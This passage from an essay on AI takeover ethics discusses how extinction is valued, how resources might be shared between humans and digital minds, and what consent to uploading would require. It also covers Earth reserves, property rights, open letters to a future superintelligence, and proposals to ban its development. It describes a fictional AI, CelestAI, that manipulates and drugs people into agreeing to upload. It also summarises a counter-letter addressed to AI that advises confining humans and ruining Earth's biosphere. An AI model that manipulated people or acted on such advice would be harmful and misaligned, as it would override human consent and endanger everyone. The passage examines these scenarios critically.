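People who agree that an AI should not kill everyone may still disagree about why. Some think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved. Narveson, for example, would see nothing wrong with extinction if everybody freely decided to have no children. Others think extinction would be a further loss because it would also end science, art and all future happiness. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. A smaller group, including the philosopher David Benatar, thinks it would be better if nobody existed, although nearly all of them oppose killing people to bring this about.

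An AI that left happy digital minds behind would divide these groups differently from one that left nothing conscious.

| What makes extinction bad or good | AI kills everyone, nothing conscious follows | AI kills everyone, happy digital minds follow | People choose to have no children, happy digital minds follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the suffering and early deaths count | Terrible | Just as terrible | Not bad |
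| The lost future counts too | Far worse than the deaths alone | Terrible for the victims, but perhaps better overall | Possibly good |
| It is better if nobody exists | The killing is wrong, but what follows is an improvement | The killing is wrong, and the new minds may be a mistake too | People were right to stop, but perhaps not to make successors |

The views in the middle row protect people least securely. They provide the strongest objection to an empty universe, but they could also justify a massacre if enough happy minds came after it. Adding a rule against killing would avoid this. The rule would seldom conflict with the aim of a large and happy future, since so little of that future depends on the Earth.

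The word "humanity" can hide this disagreement. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include a superintelligence. By that definition, an AI could kill every human being without causing human extinction. Two people could therefore both promise to prevent human extinction but disagree about whether biological humans should survive.

### A ten-thousandth of everything

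Shulman and Bostrom think that humans and digital minds could both do extremely well by sharing. They compare three policies. The "over 90%" in the table is their own rough judgement, and for the losing side's entries they assume that digital minds use resources far more efficiently than humans do.

| Digital minds get | Humans get | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
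| Nothing | 100% | Very little | 100% |
| 100% | Nothing | 100% | Nothing |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | About 99.99% | Perhaps over 90% |

We can check the judgement about humans by supposing that people value every tenfold increase in their resources equally. The world now uses about 18 trillion watts. Twenty billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars like the Sun, would supply about 4 × 10³⁴ times as much, which is between 34 and 35 tenfold increases. With a ten-thousandth of that, humans would get four fewer tenfold increases, or about 88% of the possible improvement, close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure. If there were only the Sun to share, they would get about 70%. But if people valued each extra star as much as the last, they would get only 0.01%.

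The share is also far more than survival requires. Even a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Sharing looks best before anyone knows who will be in control. If one side would otherwise take everything and leave the other nothing of value, then on Shulman and Bostrom's figures, humans should accept a 0.01% share unless they are more than 90% sure of winning. A total utilitarian on the digital side should accept a 99.99% share unless they are more than 99.99% sure of winning. Someone unsure which moral theory is right has a similar reason to share, because sharing avoids a disaster under either theory.

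The reasons change after one side has won. A total utilitarian AI could do an enormous amount of good with the two million galaxies that would be the humans' share. It could replace one human with ten digital minds that are each a hundred times better off. This would raise both total and average welfare, so the AI would have the same reason to replace each remaining human. Häggström's objection to the Milky Way preserve also applies here, because the 99.99% that the AI already has doesn't make the rest less useful.

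One theory that would stop the replacement, group prioritarianism, treats humans and digital minds as separate groups and gives extra benefits less weight the better off a group already is. Suppose digital minds are *k* times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, and the value of each group's welfare rises with its square root. The best share of resources for humans is then 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 10,000, that is almost exactly Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01%. But if value rises with the logarithm instead, humans should get half. The theory also needs a good reason to treat humans and digital minds as two groups, when it could just as well divide them into thousands or put them all in one.

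Whatever the theory, we could treat digital minds fairly without giving them unlimited claims. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would probably limit how many babies they could make, or require parents to show they could support their children. If people could copy themselves, we might make the copies share one vote. Placing similar limits on digital minds wouldn't necessarily be prejudice.

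Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating digital minds that want humans to keep their share. They compare this to the way societies support minorities who need a lot of resources, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to design a mind's wishes before it exists, as many people think it would be wrong for parents to design a child's. But they argue that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they might as well choose good ones.

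That answer is reasonable but uncomfortable. The AI in *AI 2027* breeds humanlike creatures that approve of everything it does. Humans would be doing something similar if they designed digital minds to be content with human privileges, though they would be asking for only a ten-thousandth of the universe.

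## How could people refuse?

Unlike a dog, a person can refuse to be uploaded or edited, but refusing only helps if the superintelligence has some reason to accept the answer. Its designers could forbid it to upload anyone without permission, but the best-known story about such a rule suggests that it might protect very few people.

### The AI that has to ask

*Friendship is Optimal* is a 2012 story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman. According to the summary on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, a games company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. CelestAI's goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It can do this best if people live in the game permanently, so it invents a scan that copies the brain and destroys the body. CelestAI's creator, Hanna, has programmed it not to coerce anyone, and it can scan people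 only if they agree in speech or writing.

Nearly everyone agrees to upload. To persuade a young man called David, CelestAI dwells on his failures with women. It gives an executive called Lars a virtual beer, and the story hints that it also puts alcohol into his blood to make him easier to persuade. Hanna's rule requires consent but not informed consent, so the right words count as consent even if the speaker is drunk. As more people leave, essential jobs go undone and life on Earth gets worse, which gives those who remain a reason to upload too.

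The last man on Earth is the only person who never agrees to upload. CelestAI waits for him to die and then begins turning the planet into computronium. His refusal protects his own body, but not the animals and plants that outlive him.

Gwern's *MLP* reports that readers split evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. Iceman has since questioned the story's picture of AI. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) points out that the language model GPT-4 describes what people want fairly well, apparently because it learned from human writing. But CelestAI also understands what people want, and uses that knowledge to get them to agree.

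### What would count as consent?

Doctors are supposed to make sure that patients understand a treatment, are capable of deciding about it and aren't under pressure. Consent to uploading requires more. People should be told that philosophers disagree about whether they would survive, and they should have a decent life to go back to if they say no. Agreeing to a scan shouldn't count as agreeing to everything an AI could do with the file, such as copying the person, editing them or running them for a million years.

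He should also have to repeat his answer after a month or so, because nobody can reverse a destructive scan. TV Tropes lists among the story's horrors that CelestAI never stops asking and that a yes counts even if someone says it in anger. A waiting period would help with this. Suppose CelestAI asks once a day, and a person who doesn't want to go gives in one time in 10,000. After 30 years, about two-thirds of such people will have agreed. If they had to give in again a month later, and the two slips were unrelated, only about one in 9,000 would have. CelestAI could still get round the waiting period by making the whole month miserable.

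Requiring people to consent in exact words would help much less. In a story published by Strange Horizons, an AI that isn't allowed to infer consent rejects "I suppose so" and "Yeah" before it accepts a "Yes". This produces a clear record, but the person knows no more about the procedure than before.

In the easiest case, the driver can turn down the offer and carry on as he was. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 427*, describes an optimistic essay in which humanity deliberately divides itself once uploading is possible, and people choose whether to merge with machines, leave, or stay on Earth unaltered. The driver could consent in that world even without knowing whether he would survive, just as patients consent to experimental surgery. But people can lose the freedom to refuse without anyone threatening them. If nine-tenths of his town accept the offer, the hospital may close, so someone would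 have to keep it open for the people who stayed.

Consent is harder to judge when the offer is made as the Earth declines. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes about takeover deaths imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, a poor life in their bodies and a life a thousand times better as software. Most people would choose the upload, but the commenter thought this was "pretty ambiguous consent at best". Another commenter said that many religious people would fear being uploaded more than dying.

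Whether the driver's yes is valid depends partly on who caused the decline. If an asteroid is coming and scanning is the only way to save anyone, the offer is a rescue. If the AI's own waste heat is making the Earth unlivable, the offer is more like a robber's demand for money. Handing over your wallet may be sensible, but that doesn't make the robbery acceptable. The AI should still respect the driver's choice, since refusing to scan him would leave him worse off, but his agreement wouldn't excuse what it did to the Earth. And if Greenblatt is right that sheltering people would take barely more of an AI's resources than scanning them, an AI that says "upload or die" could usually offer shelter as well.

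Scanning people at the moment of death resembles organ donation. The person has little left to lose and can decide years in advance. The main danger is the timing, because a scan works best if preservation starts while the heart is still beating. An AI that wants a good scan therefore has a reason to declare death early. Hospitals deal with a similar conflict by keeping transplant surgeons out of the decision about when a donor has died. A singleton couldn't offer that separation, since it would control both the scanning and the decision about when someone has died.

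### Approval after the fact

Suppose the AI scans the driver in his sleep, without asking, and the upload is delighted. Greenblatt finds such cases messy, especially if the AI scanned the person because it correctly predicted that they would approve. He doesn't count such uploads as deaths, though he says counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates.

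The upload's approval is weak evidence that the scan was right. If the scan killed the driver and created somebody new, the person giving thanks is not the one who died. The AI could also have edited the upload, or run only the copies it expected to be grateful.

Predicting beforehand that someone would consent is more defensible. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want it, but they can't assume this if the patient has already refused. In *Malette v. Shulman*, a Canadian case, a doctor gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who was carrying a card that refused transfusions. He may well have saved her life, but in 1990 an appeal court upheld an award of $20,000 to her. By that standard, an AI could perhaps scan a dying stranger whose wishes it couldn't find out, but not someone who had refused, even if it expected the upload to be grateful.

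### The Earth as a reserve

People who refuse would need somewhere to live. One proposal is to keep the Earth for everyone who wants a body and put the computers elsewhere. Reserving the Earth would take only a tiny share of an expanding AI's resources.

Someone in an online discussion suggested that the AI could still convert a large part of the planet's mass by replacing most of the core with computronium of the same mass. Gravity at the surface wouldn't change, because a sphere pulls on things outside it as if all its mass were at the centre, and electromagnets could replace the magnetic field. But all the heat from the core would have to come out through the ground, so the heat limit on computers at the surface would apply to the core too. An AI with a Dyson swarm would therefore gain very little computing power from the replacement.

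A reserve would need constant steering of the collectors to let sunlight through, and it would also need rules about births. If the population grew by 1% a year, eight billion people would become more than eight trillion in about 700 years. Long before that, crowding could force people to accept uploading even if they were officially free to refuse.

The AI might also want far fewer people in the reserve, in case they built a rival. A promise to preserve humanity wouldn't rule that out, because a few thousand people in a space station could count as humanity. The promise would have to cover everyone now alive and specify where they could live.

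### Property and boundaries

Property rights might protect people if AIs had reasons to respect them. In an online debate about AI takeover, one side argued that if humans owned 0.001% of all wealth, taking it might not be worth the trouble. Similarly, the rest of the world could rob any small town, but it would gain little and might have to fight.

The other side objected that even though people might own little, an AI could gain a lot by killing them, because they live on 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of useful material. The reply was that people need only enough money to pay for a habitable place, and that nobody is likely to take the Earth apart until the economy has grown enormously. That might be true, but by Binder's estimates the growth could be quick.

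A more basic problem is that nobody owns the things people would most need to keep, such as sunlight. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming the Sun or the planets, and the deed to a house doesn't include the sunlight that falls on it. An AI could therefore freeze the Earth by blocking sunlight without trespassing on anyone's land. English law offers a limited precedent for protecting access to light. If a window has had daylight for 20 years, its owner can usually stop a neighbour from blocking the light. A similar right for the whole planet would cover sunlight and temperature, but somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce it.

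An AI that respected boundaries for their own sake wouldn't need anyone to enforce them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in a series of posts called *«Boundaries»* (2022), uses the word for whatever separates a living thing or group from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the idea in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), where Clippy is the paperclip maximiser. He argues that decency depends partly on how we treat those whose values differ from ours, not just on having good values ourselves. By that standard, an AI that killed everyone to make hedonium would be too much like Clippy, even if pleasure is better than paperclips.

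This seems the best kind of motive to hope for, because the AI wouldn't have to like people or agree with them. But humans don't hold it very firmly. When Greenblatt asked whether people would replace peaceful aliens with computronium, one commenter expected that we would respect most of their wishes but might upload them anyway because the benefits were so large. Another thought that if an alien society wanted to turn itself and its children into paperclips, many people would demand that we intervene by force. Critics also doubt that training would happen to produce this motive. One said that if we had good reason to expect it, AI alignment would be 90% solved.

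The AI would also need a good account of what a boundary protects. A rule that protected only people's bodies would permit nearly everything CelestAI did before the scan, because CelestAI overcame people's resistance by talking to them. An adequate rule would have to cover manipulation and make clear whether protecting the driver's garden also protects the sunlight that falls on it.

Limiting an AI to morally permissible acts would protect people who refuse only if the correct moral theory gives them a right to refuse. Under hedonistic utilitarianism, the only permissible act might be to convert everyone. Designers could also add a separate rule that the AI must accept a refusal whichever moral theory it believes. Adding the rule seems wiser than relying on the correct theory to protect people, because nobody could easily check a superintelligence's moral reasoning.

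### Letters to a future AI

If people's safety depends on the AI's goals, they could try writing to it. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) gives an AI reasons why exterminating humanity isn't in its interest. Turchin says the AI should use the latest version he has authorised or, if he dies, one authorised by a person he won't name but expects the AI to identify.

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) assumes an AI that neither loves nor hates people, and gives reasons it might still spare them. The AI might later discover a use for people, and keeping them could take fewer resources than bringing them back. Seizing their property might make other AIs distrust it. The apparent chance to kill everyone might be a trap or a simulated test. And if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, it could set the variable that counts them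 to infinity and shut down. Miller's *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40%, and says our best hope is that even an unaligned AI might see some practical benefit in keeping us.

Chakrabarti (2025) rewrote the letter to also ask the AI to spare the ecosystems people depend on. The new version asks the AI to wait, perhaps for hundreds of years, and to hold long discussions with a representative group of people before it replaces anyone, but this would not give people a veto.

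The requests in the letters differ. *An Open Letter to the AI* requests help developing mind uploading to preserve human consciousness. An AI seeking permission to scan everyone could cite this letter, even though its writer can't consent for anyone else.

A counter-letter, also addressed to AI, answers the 2023 appeal point by point. It calls the trap and simulation arguments religion aimed at machines. It accepts that an AI might someday need humans, but says that a few thousand would be enough, just as protecting sloths doesn't require a billion of them. Because people would never stop scheming to regain control, it recommends keeping them in a space habitat where the AI could cut off life support or release sedatives. It also suggests deliberately ruining the Earth's biosphere so that escaped humans would have nowhere to rebuild. Its tone is unpleasant, but its point about numbers is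 the best objection to the appeal, because most of the appeal's arguments are reasons to keep some humans but few are reasons to keep eight billion.

These letters are unlikely to persuade a finished superintelligence, which could think of every argument in them and test each one for mistakes. Chakrabarti has the more plausible hope that the text will enter future models' training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding many documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the models worse.

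That experiment used many documents, though, and a 5,000-word letter would be only one part in two billion of a ten-trillion-word training set. The training set would also include the counter-letter and the comments that call the appeal pathetic. The models in the experiment were far from superintelligent, so nobody knows whether the effect would last.

Even a letter that worked could have bad effects. One commenter worried that arguments like these might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving it any reason to make their lives worth living. Others thought the warnings about traps and simulations could look like threats or blackmail. For influencing training data, many ordinary accounts of AIs accepting a refusal would probably do more good than one plea.

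### Not building it

The surest way to refuse is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to control it. Unlike a takeover, which might be permanent, a ban can be lifted later. Even a long delay would lose almost none of the reachable universe.

Delay matters much more to people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them or offer them a scan. A ban would therefore also take the choice away from people who would have said yes, which is a reason to make it temporary rather than permanent. It may be hard to enforce, since any country that ignored it could gain a decisive advantage. That favours an agreement that countries can verify, for example by monitoring large data centres.

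In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about risks from technology, published a nonbinding statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton and Wozniak, who had once been optimistic about living under robots. Requiring public support is a kind of collective consent, but a majority that wanted superintelligence still couldn't agree to a scan on the driver's behalf.

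Most calls in 2026 were for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. But in February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

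Later that September, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI had stopped training its newest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about superintelligence. As of early October 2026, none of these steps prohibits anyone from building a superintelligence.

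Most of the other protections also have to be in place before a singleton exists, because they depend on someone able to enforce a refusal. Courts can enforce property rights while they have some power over whoever breaks them. Rival AIs can punish one another for breaking a treaty about the Earth. Once a singleton has control, people could still appeal to its motives, or hope that aliens or simulators would reward it for sparing them, but they could not make it keep a promise.

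People therefore need to test any rules while they can still change them. Hanna wrote her ban on coercion before CelestAI had any power, but she defined coercion so narrowly that CelestAI could get a man drunk and then ask for his consent to be uploaded. She also defined "human" poorly. CelestAI later uploads aliens who happen to fit the definition and turns those who don't into computronium without asking.
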